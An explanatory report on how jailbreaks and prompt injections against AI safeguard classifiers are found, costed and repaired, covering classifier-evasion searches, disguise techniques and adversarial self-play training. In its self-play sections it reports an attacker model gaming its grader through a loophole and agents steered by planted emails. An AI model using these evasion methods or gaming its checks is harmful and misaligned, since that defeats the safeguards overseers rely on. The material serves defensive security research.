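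The attack would be harder for an outsider. The method took months of research and development. Davies and colleagues withheld some details, and experienced engineers who tried to build the attack from the public paper had to do substantial further work. The search dealt only with the classifiers, so the researchers added a simple human-found jailbreak to get past the main model's own refusals. The companies had also exempted the researchers' accounts from bans, and so many flagged queries would probably get an ordinary account closed. Anthropic had designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, and the attack does not show that they fail at that.

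The number of queries an attack needs also partly indicates how strong a defence is. Davies and colleagues ran the same search against a simple classifier, a small general-purpose model with written instructions to block harmful requests, and beat it in 25,000 to 30,000 queries. Beating the two commercial classifiers took more than 20 times as many, so they added a lot of work for the attacker even though they failed. The search by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 46 queries to get past PIGuard, but it received much richer feedback and had a different goal, so the gap reflects more than the quality of the defences.

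### Development cost, running cost and elapsed time

Comparing $330 with the 3,700 hours of the public challenge exaggerates the savings from automation, because the $330 pays only for running a finished method, while the hours include inventing the attack and all the failed attempts. It is fairer to compare the automated search with the institute's own experts, who also start with methods they have developed over years. At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $700, which is of the same order as the search. The main saving is that the search needs little of the expert's time and many copies of it can run at once.

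An attacker's spending therefore has to be divided up. Let D be the cost of developing a method and C the cost of running it once against one version of a defence. If the method works against k versions, and each resulting jailbreak yields n harmful answers before the defender blocks it, the average cost of an answer is

D/(k × n) + C/n + q,

where q is the cost of asking the question itself. The table uses the $330 running cost and an invented development cost of $100,000, and leaves out q, which is probably small.

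| Versions attacked (k) | Answers from each jailbreak (n) | Development cost per answer | Running cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $100,000 | $330 |
| 1 | 100 | $1,000 | $3.30 |
| 100 | 1 | $1,000 | $330 |
| 100 | 100 | $10 | $3.30 |

Universal jailbreaks save attackers a lot of time, money and queries, because someone who needs a hundred answers has to find only one jailbreak instead of a hundred. Fast repair reduces the number of answers an attacker gets from each jailbreak, even if it can't prevent the next breach.

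The formula also separates two kinds of fix. If a fix blocks only the jailbreak the attacker has found, the attacker can get a new one by paying C again, a few hundred dollars. If it defeats the whole method, the attacker has to pay the development cost, D, again. Fixes of the first kind only raise k, which spreads D over more versions.

The valid period depends on elapsed time, not on D or C. A search of 660,000 queries takes nearly eight days at one query a second, 18 hours at ten a second and less than two hours at a hundred. An attacker who has to stay below a service's usage limits, or spread the queries over many accounts to avoid notice, may need far longer to run the same $330 search.

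A new method can thus produce very different valid periods for similar defences. The first classifier to face it may last for months while the attackers develop the method, but the next version may last only as long as another search takes. If that search takes one day and the owner needs ten days to repair each breach, then under the simple model of the race the system is exposed for 10 days in every 11, or 91% of the time. This assumes that each new version is no harder to break and that the attacker's accounts stay open.

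Defenders who search for jailbreaks themselves can spend much more than attackers. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip, here adjusted to the speed of Nvidia's A100) to look for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6. That would take one chip about 80 years. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put one part of the search at 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation used by the model under attack. It also said that its attackers had become more efficient, so the two totals don't show whether the search became more or less thorough. OpenAI's searches cost more than the institute's few hundred dollars partly because OpenAI tried many methods and wanted to find every serious weakness, whereas an attacker can stop at the first one that works.

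### What a jailbreak costs in quality

A jailbreak can get past the safeguards and still leave the attacker with poor answers. If the attacker has to disguise the request in a code, for example, the model may decode it wrongly or lose track of the problem. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Anthropic, measured it for 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless science questions. The team assumed that the results carry over to harmful questions.

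Jailbreaks lowered the scores of stronger models much less. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the test, lost 33.1% of its baseline score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards, so the set is more realistic than a collection of academic examples, but most of the jailbreaks no longer got past the current classifiers.

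The best handmade attack evaded the classifier in 84% of cases on two models but reduced the models' ability by 10% to 14%. Some complex codes evaded it in 52% to 92% of cases but reduced ability by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced ability by less than 5% on all three of the models that Anthropic protects with these classifiers, and Zhu and colleagues found that versions better at evading the classifier did not reduce it more. OpenAI's search produced a similar result for hacking. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 solved 83.0% of a set of security tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

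Long tasks may be an exception. When Opus 4.6 had to work through biology assignments with tools and helper agents, nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues call this result preliminary. In the jailbreaks that use a code, the model often slipped back into plain text, which a real monitor would flag, and a more skilled attacker might adapt the jailbreaks so that they lower the score less. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also did badly on these tasks, but they attribute this to another part of the prompt, which a real attacker would probably rewrite. A company therefore can't count on a jailbroken model's answers being poor enough to protect it, especially as its models improve.

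### Whether the attack survived a repair

Zhu and colleagues also used 25 harmful biology prompts to test whether Boundary Point Jailbreaking still evaded Anthropic's classifiers. It did so for 92% to 100% of the prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With so few prompts, the true rate for the model at 92% (23 of 25) could be as low as about 74%. An attempt counted as an evasion if the classifier did not block the exchange, presumably even when the model itself refused, so the share of prompts that produced useful answers may be lower.

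Davies and colleagues told Anthropic and the other company about the attack at least six weeks before publishing it in February 2026, and both companies reproduced it and began work on countermeasures. In a paper that appeared in May, Zhu and colleagues ran the search afresh against Anthropic's deployed classifiers, found 135 attack strings, and then scored those strings with the latest deployed classifier. They do not say whether either version already contained a fix for this attack, so it is unclear whether their result shows that the attack survives a fix.

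If Anthropic had not yet released a fix, the test shows only that the weakness was still open. If the search ran after a fix, the fix may have blocked the original strings, but it did not stop the method, and the attacker only had to run one more search. If the search came before a fix and the scoring after it, the fix failed to block even existing strings. The high evasion rate reflects poorly on the classifier in all three cases, but only the last two would be evidence that a fix had failed. The test also left out account bans, which would make the search harder.

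OpenAI reported a clearer but less demanding before-and-after test for GPT-5.6. The best jailbreak from its automated search succeeded on 10.0% of security tasks with safeguards on, and on none after OpenAI added further protections. The retest covered only that jailbreak. To learn how many more queries an attacker would now need, someone would have to run the search again on the updated system.

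### Automated attacks in real use

Criminals and governments already use AI to automate attacks on computer networks. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that attackers used agent software built for authorised security tests to find and exploit weak points in services connected to the internet, and that some organisations suffered outages or break-ins. The attackers used common tools against existing kinds of weaknesses, but their attacks were faster and more persistent than before, at low cost.

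The NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 also says that AI makes attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute", according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. The agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents but did not attribute it to new kinds of attack. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, he blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale.

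Laboratory agents such as those in *Claudini* also owed most of their success to combining and tuning known methods. But the NCSC is describing attacks on companies and public bodies, many of which run old software and neglect basic precautions. Its findings show that attackers will adopt automation when it is cheap, but not that anyone outside a laboratory has run a search like Boundary Point Jailbreaking against an AI company's classifiers.

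The NCSC also reports that some attackers buy access to AI models from illegal resellers. Although this trade is in access rather than jailbreaks, it could lower the cost of finding jailbreaks. A search that needs hundreds of thousands of flagged queries also needs a supply of accounts, which resellers may be able to provide. C would then include the price of those accounts, which could easily exceed the $330 the institute paid for its queries.

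Other attackers avoid the problem by using open models. The AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques cheaply remove such a model's refusals, that users can switch off any separate monitor, and that the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls. The NCSC has seen Russian groups adapt and retrain open models. If an open model can handle the task, jailbreaking a commercial model is worth no more to an attacker than the cost of using the open one, however strong the commercial model's safeguards are.

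Making jailbreaks expensive is therefore most useful as a defence when attackers need a leading model. That advantage is temporary, because the cost of building a model of any given ability has been falling quickly. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can still delay cheap, widespread misuse and give governments and companies time to prepare.

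## From a discovered attack to a deployed fix

The harm a working attack does depends largely on how long it keeps working. To stop it, the defender has to notice the attack, reproduce it, generate variants, label data, retrain the system or add a rule, check for false alarms, release the new version and confirm that the fix holds. AI has sped up the middle steps the most. Noticing an attack and approving a release still depend heavily on people.

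### Repair by hand

The largest public record of people repairing defences comes from Tensor Trust, a game launched in 2023. Each player guards a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model, and tries to persuade other players' models to grant access. Owners can read every attack on their account and see whether it worked. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024.

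When an owner changed the defence within a week of a breach, the median delay was 2.9 hours. But owners returned to the game within a week after only 27% of the 12,531 breaches. They changed their defence in 78% of those cases, so a change followed about 21% of all breaches. The 2.9-hour median therefore applies only to attentive owners, and the median over all breaches would be more than a week. A company with a security team should resemble the attentive owners, but many organisations neglect their defences much as absent players do.

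Some of the quick changes may also have had little to do with the breach, because active players seem to have edited their defences often anyway. Players were only 3.3 percentage points more likely to change their defence within a day of a successful attack than within a day of a failed one on the same account.

The changes did help. Chen and colleagues grouped near-copies of an attack into families, then compared each family's success against the repaired account with its success against other accounts over the same periods. After a change, success against the repaired account fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to the others (95% interval 13 to 36). The estimate covers only 203 breaches, because the family had to have attacked both the repaired account and other accounts before and after the change. The median delay before repair in those cases was 16.8 hours, so the estimate doesn't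 show how well repairs worked at the more typical delay of 2.9 hours.

The repairs worked best against exact copies of the text that had caused the breach. The relative fall in success rate was 47.4 points for those copies and 16.5 points under a looser definition of an attack family. The exact text still succeeded in 36% of later attempts, down from 86% before the change.

The attack records also helped attackers. Of the attacks that had beaten them, owners used 10.0% against somebody else within a week, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached them. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether owners could still repair their defences if a warning described the technique without including the full text. An AI company that publishes a jailbreak before other companies have fixed it faces the same problem.

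### Where the hours go

Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a safeguard classifier, has automated most of the work of repairing it when a new threat appears. Each repair took 40 to 90 hours by hand, and the team could handle three or four threats a month. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated system, which takes 16 hours, or 24 if the first round of training falls short. About two of those hours are human work.

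| Step | Time at Sangfor | What AI does | What still has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and confirm | 2 hours, after an unmeasured delay | Groups unfamiliar traffic | Enough examples, and a person's decision |
| Reproduce and generate variants | 5 hours | Writes about 4,000 examples | Nothing, unless the models write poor examples |
| Check labels and select data | 3 hours | Applies a boundary that staff drew at the start | Nothing, as a rule |
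| Retrain and test | 6 hours, or 14 with extra training | Trains, scores and chooses the next action | Staff take over after two failures |
| Release | Not reported | Returns the new version to production | Release review |
| Confirm that the fix holds | Not reported | Reruns fixed tests | New attacks on the repaired version |

Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats without handing them to staff. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models could not write good training examples. Ming and colleagues say that the number of repairs now depends on how quickly new threats appear and pass release review, not on engineering effort.

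The published ranges imply that repair became about two to six times as fast. That is a large improvement, but it would not keep up with the thirtyfold faster attacks in the earlier example. Under the simple model of the race, repairing six times as fast would still leave that system exposed 36% of the time, compared with 10% at human speed.

### Noticing the attack

Sangfor's staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, their own red-teaming, research papers and security forums, because new techniques vary too much for software to detect them reliably. Software helps more with new kinds of harmful content. It measures how far each conversation is from the training data and groups the most unfamiliar ones. When a group has at least 30 conversations, a person decides whether it is a new threat, a harmless change in how customers use the product, or noise. An attacker who needs only a few answers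 may never produce a group that large.

Ming and colleagues kept the human decision on purpose. If the system retrained on whatever looked suspicious, attackers could feed it misleading examples.

The trigger for an update can also fail completely. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a safeguard that updates itself when it receives unfamiliar prompts. Ming and colleagues tested it on six of Sangfor's new threats. It flagged no examples of two of them, both kinds of misinformation, because the text looked ordinary. For the other four, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples as unfamiliar.

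If attacks change slowly, a detector can sometimes keep itself up to date. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They then retrained a detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of jailbreaks missed from 4% to 0.3%, about the same as if people had labelled everything.

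The method works because most new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for the detector to recognise them. It fails on a wholly new attack because the detector labels the attack as harmless and then trains on that label. Piet and colleagues studied only human-written jailbreaks and assumed that nobody was adapting them to the detector. An automated attacker that searches for jailbreaks the detector misses breaks that assumption.

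Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor for new attacks. It extracts the suspected jailbreak from a prompt, combines it with other harmful questions and checks whether the model answers them. The monitor was less accurate overall than the detector, missing 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it caught some machine-generated attacks that the detector had missed. Because of the false alarms, they recommend using it to alert analysts, not to retrain a detector automatically.

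A monitor can't detect an attack in activity it doesn't cover. Outside testers reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents in October 2026, and OpenAI has since reported wider coverage.

### From one example to a family of attacks

After noticing an attack, the defender usually has only a few examples of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a defender could do with that few. They used six jailbreak strategies:

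- an attacking model that keeps refining its prompt (the PAIR method)
- a harmful request inside a writing or coding task
- an instruction to add a warning instead of refusing
- a long prompt full of examples in which a model complies
- a conversation that moves gradually towards the forbidden topic
- a request in code

For each strategy, the defender saw at least one successful attack. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at other harmful requests, and the defender used them in one of five repair methods. The table shows the results when the defender had seen only one example of each strategy. The defender had not seen the unfamiliar variants, which were altered versions of the same six strategies.

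| Repair method | What it changes | Familiar attacks | Unfamiliar variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the classifier that reads requests | Success fell more than 240-fold | Success fell more than 15-fold |
| Regex | Adds text patterns to block | Success fell more than 15-fold | Much weaker than on familiar attacks |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Smaller fall | Much weaker than on familiar attacks |
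| Guard few-shot | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks | Smaller fall | Held up better than the two above |
| Defence prompt | Adds wording to the user's request | Smaller fall | Sometimes better than on familiar attacks |

Text patterns are quick to add and easy to inspect, but an attacker can often get around them by changing the wording. The retrained classifier handled new wording better, largely because of the imitations in its training data. About 12% of all attacks, familiar and unfamiliar, succeeded against the classifier trained only on the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it was also trained on all the imitations. The imitations are easy to produce, so defenders gain a lot from automating this step.

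All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests. The increase was smallest for guard fine-tuning, but Peng and colleagues note that its training data included harmless requests from the same collection they used to measure refusals. This overlap probably made the increase smaller than it would be on other traffic.

The experiment also did not test the hardest part of noticing an attack, because it assumed that the defender could recognise harmful replies after the model had sent them. The unfamiliar variants came from a fixed list, and nobody searched for new attacks that would get past the repaired systems. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid repair may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

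Sangfor's system has since used a similar approach on real traffic. A language model infers the rules of a disguise, such as rewriting requests in classical Chinese, from at least 30 examples. The system then applies those rules to plain requests from a store of more than 100,000. Half of the new examples are harmless, so the classifier learns that the disguise alone is not a reason to block. Three models write the examples, partly because a single model too often refuses to write harmful ones.

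The results carried over to other attacks of the same type. Ming and colleagues tested the classifier on three published jailbreaks that used the same disguises as Sangfor's threats but had not contributed to the training data. Over the six rounds of repair, its F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) on these jailbreaks rose from 75, 82 and 71 out of 100 to 94, 97 and 92.

### Labels, retraining and false alarms

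A classifier can fail on a new threat by blocking harmless requests as well as by missing attacks. Before repairs, Sangfor's classifier missed 57% of requests for help with gambling, which the company's rules forbid. It caught nearly all harmful requests disguised as role-play, but it also flagged 67% of harmless role-play requests. After repairs, it missed about 1% of the gambling requests and flagged under 2% of the harmless role-play requests. A repair can therefore reduce false alarms, provided the training data includes harmless requests that resemble the attack.

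The choice of retraining data makes a large difference. For gambling, retraining only on examples that the old classifier got wrong or was unsure about produced false alarms on 8.8% of harmless requests. Adding some examples that the old classifier had handled well, mostly from the side where it made fewer mistakes, cut this to 1.5%.

Sangfor's system releases a new version only if the F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and the score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. If the new score is below 90, the system generates new data. If it is between 90 and 95, or the score on an earlier threat has fallen by more than 5 points, the system runs the extra training. Each version starts from the same base model and trains on the data from all earlier repairs, which makes a bad version easy to discard. After six rounds, no repaired threat's score had fallen by as much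 as one point.

Tensor Trust had a simpler check for false alarms. Before a new defence could go live, the game tested whether the owner's own access code still worked. Fewer than half of the 118,377 defences that players saved went live.

Sometimes the written policy has to change as well as the classifier. With Sharma and colleagues' approach, engineers can edit the policy and have a model generate new training data to match, without waiting for people to label thousands of examples.

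### Dividing the work between stages

The cost of running a classifier limits which fixes a company can afford. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers fixed a weakness by having the classifier check each reply together with its request, but this made the safeguards 50% more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the cost in two steps, as the table shows.

| Anthropic system | Computation (first row = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
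|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious traffic | 28 | 0.036% |
| Check of the main model's internal values first, classifier for suspicious traffic | 3.5 | 0.050% |

For suspicious exchanges, the last system combines the scores of the first check and the classifier. This works well because the two make different mistakes. Anthropic estimates the extra computation at about 1% of that needed to run the model.

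Little of the newest system's improvement in refusal rate comes from its new stages. Its rate is 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the first published version, but the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. The new stages mainly let the system use less compute and, judging by the red-teaming, make it more resistant to attack.

Stages also give engineers another way to respond to a new attack. The first check doesn't refuse anything itself, so they can set it to flag more traffic without directly blocking more harmless users. This takes extra computation and helps only if the second classifier detects the attack. The first check also takes very few resources to train, and engineers can try many versions at once. However, it uses the internal values of one particular model, so a new main model needs a new check.

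Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the software around a classifier could act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system from end to end. Retraining the classifier would not fix such a fault. They also warn that engineers who rely only on machine-generated tests may tune a system to those tests, so people should keep attacking it regularly.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes faults in product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering the safeguards. The AI Security Institute found these during testing that began in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 that August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to product changes, changes in policy enforcement, and more training for the classifiers. Somebody had to work out which kind of fix each report needed,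 and the two teams met about once a week.

### Release and published repair times

Companies seldom publish how long a repair took, and the times they do publish start and stop at different points.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust, 2023–24 | Breach | Changed defence, if within a week | Median of 2.9 hours |
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Report to OpenAI | Fix | Within one business day |
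| Flaw in a ChatGPT feature's virtual machines, 2025 | Report to OpenAI | Patch | Within two weeks |
| Sangfor's classifier, 2026 | Staff begin to confirm the threat | Retrained version passes its tests | 16 to 24 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | US export controls | US government lifts the controls | 19 days |

The one-day repair fixed a serious vulnerability. Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had combined ordinary software flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself. About half the time, this let them control the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI does not say how long the flaws had existed before the report. The two-week figure comes from Aurascape, the security company that found the other flaw. Aurascape says OpenAI confirmed that flaw on the day it was reported.

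Only the game measures time from when the first attacker has a working attack. The other measurements don't cover the full repair time, which includes any time the attack goes unnoticed. The published cases probably also make repairs look faster than they usually are, since companies have little reason to publicise slow ones.

The Fable 5 case shows how long approval can take. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and the government imposed controls two days later. It lifted them on June 30, after 19 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Anthropic first sent certain risky prompts to a less advanced model as a stopgap. It then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of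 cases. CAISI evaluated both the old and the new safeguards. The 19 days include negotiations with the government, so they don't show how long the classifier itself took.

Anthropic has since tried to speed up the early steps. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the company is setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. Anthropic also invites researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

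More reports also mean more triage. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easily attackers could find it. Reviewers can raise the calculated score, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

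A hurried fix may also need a second repair to undo its side effects. Anthropic accepted many false alarms on biology when it launched Fable 5, then later adjusted the classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. An attack may therefore stop working long before harmless users get normal service back.

### Whether the fix holds

Rerunning the original attack, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, doesn't show how hard it would be to find a new one. Sangfor's records offer some evidence, because Ming and colleagues scored every version of the classifier on threats that later repairs would address. One was a jailbreak that disguises requests as mathematics. Five repairs for other threats raised the F1 score on this jailbreak only from 58 to 69. The sixth repair, which targeted it, raised the score to 97.

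Extra training on known threats can weaken a classifier's defence against an unfamiliar one. In the fifth round, it improved the scores on all five threats the classifier had already encountered, but lowered the score on the mathematical jailbreak from 73 to 69, only slightly above the previous version's 67. This kind of automated repair quickly blocks known families of attacks, but does little to slow the search for a new one.

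Anthropic patched several weaknesses that government testers had found in its early classifiers. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the usual checks. Anthropic responded to this jailbreak more broadly, by redesigning the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

The best way to learn whether a fix holds is to let capable attackers try again after each change. OpenAI and the AI Security Institute did this repeatedly in 2025. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak for biology, and its attempts triggered so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. A year later, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, so the improvement in biology did not guarantee protection for other topics or later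 models.

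## Defenders that train against automated attackers

In adversarial training, a company attacks its own system before anyone else does, collects the attacks that work and trains the system to resist them. In the earlier model of a race to find a given weakness, this increases the defender's search rate.

Training on a fixed list of attacks works poorly, because the model can learn to recognise just those attacks. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 standard prompt injections so that the harmful action came several steps later. They left the attacker's goal, the position of the injection and the target tool unchanged. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained on fixed attacks, let through 6% of the originals and 21% of the rewrites. For TSGuard, a filter, the figure rose from 8% to 54%. Some developers therefore train against attackers that keep changing.

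### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has a built-in agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf, so instructions hidden in a web page or email can do a lot of harm. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find such attacks. While planning an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns everything the agent did, including reasoning that outsiders can't see. The model revises the draft several times before finalizing it.

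Some of the resulting attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent, giving priority to the attacks that currently succeed. Engineers also use records of these attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model, and they can add techniques seen in real attacks to the training process. By December 2025, one such discovery had led to a retrained agent, which OpenAI released to all Atlas users.

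OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. The company doesn't give success rates from before and after the update, or the time from discovery to release, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It doesn't expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved.

### Self-play step by step

In self-play, the attacker and the defender train at the same time, so each faces an opponent that keeps improving. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI used this method to train an attacker model called GPT-Red. Each round has seven steps:

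1. Software chooses a task, such as researching a question on the web, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a web page or an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as stealing private data.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, studies the results and submits a final version.
4. Programs and AI judges check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
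5. Software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it reached its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing the task.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

The validity check matters because an attacker will exploit any gap in the rules. It might, for example, edit a part of the system that no outsider could reach. In the jailbreak training, Wallace and colleagues also rejected requests that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for a translation, since the answer would tell the user nothing new. Some loopholes remained, though. In one exercise, the defender's instructions banned emojis and other symbols, and the attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese because the grading program counted Chinese characters as symbols.

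### Why the defender must also do useful work

If a defender earned rewards only for resisting attacks, the best strategy would be to do nothing. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, avoid this by giving the defender 1 point for completing a task safely, −0.2 for staying safe but not finishing, and −1 if the attack succeeds. A defender that never does anything scores −0.2 every time. One that completes a share s of its tasks safely and falls for attacks on a share c scores on average

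s − c − 0.2 × (1 − s − c).

This is better than −0.2 whenever s is more than two-thirds of c. For instance, a defender that is fooled on 30% of its tasks still does better by working than by refusing if it completes more than 20% of them safely.

When Yang and colleagues removed the reward for progress on the user's task, the share of tasks that the agent completed safely under attack fell from 83% to 49%. Without any attack, completion fell from 78% to 57%. Attack success rose from 4% to 12%, so rewarding useful work had not made the agent less safe.

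Defences that weren't trained against automated attackers can look excellent if researchers count only the attacks they stop. In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced about a dozen such defences on the AgentDyn benchmark, where some tasks legitimately require the agent to follow instructions in outside documents. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken, stopped all 560 attacks, but the agent completed only 3 of 60 ordinary tasks, compared with 27 without a defence.

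### GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. They trained it with about as much computation as the company had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest documented safety training run. To get enough training tasks, they adapted ones that OpenAI already used to train its products by adding a place for an attacker to interfere. The attacks could arrive in emails, calendar entries, web pages, code or images. When OpenAI trains its products on new kinds of work, it can convert those tasks too.

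GPT-Red trained against many defenders. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Against several, it had to look for each model's weaknesses. After one run with nine defenders, attacks found against one model did not always work on the other eight. Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a defender that never changed, and these became good at beating it but did worse against others.

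A smaller experiment compared three ways of training a defender: against an attacker that never changed, against one that could also test drafts on the defender, and against one that trained alongside it. The last produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender.

The researchers recreated a 2025 public contest in indirect prompt injection, where the attack is hidden in material the model reads, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, none of which it had trained on, and the human contestants in 13%. Part of the difference comes from practice on the target. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's extra training, did about as well as the people when it had to write one attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red could also test its drafts, and it did better still. Wallace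 and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

The extra training seems to matter most on hard targets. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept making progress. GPT-Red also attacked a real AI system that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the system to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

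### What GPT-5.6 gained

GPT-Red found working attacks against every model in the GPT-5 series before GPT-5.6. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 did not take part in the self-play because GPT-Red had finished training by then. The table shows how GPT-5.6 did in tests and how much of each test was unfamiliar.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was unfamiliar | Result |
|---|---|---|
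| Strong attacks and types of task held back from training | The attacks, and in some sets the tasks | Resisted over 50% in every set and 89% in the best |
| GPT-Red attacking afresh in the contest scenarios | The scenarios, but not the attacker | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Stored attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | The individual attacks at most | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
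| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | The attackers | None succeeded |

The first two rows are compatible because the first test was deliberately harder. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked on a test model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for the test. They also held back one set of tasks from every domain and all the coding-agent tasks. Grading errors and ambiguous cases made a perfect score impossible on some tests. In the worst set, the attacks still succeeded nearly half the time, so the training helped much less there than the other rows suggest.

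Only the last row has attackers from outside OpenAI, but it tests a fixed set of attacks. The contestants wrote them for older models, and Jain and colleagues found that attacks that beat one model often fail on another. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the same people could do against GPT-5.6.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways and the models between them had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. OpenAI reports that the model's general abilities were unaffected and attributes the gains to better resistance rather than to refusing legitimate requests.

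### Later models

OpenAI added more results to GPT-5.6's system card in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive through the chat, succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on the Terra version and 2.94% on the Luna version.

In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that continued training of this kind, along with other changes, had raised resistance to indirect attacks from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the success rate per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 18 attempts on GPT-5.6 and about 330 on GPT-6 Astra. That is a large gain, but an attacker who could make attempts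 30 times as fast would complete 330 in less time than 18 took before.

GPT-6 Astra's resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%. This score could mean that the model is very hard to break, or that the attacker has become too weak to test it. OpenAI plans to train stronger versions of GPT-Red.

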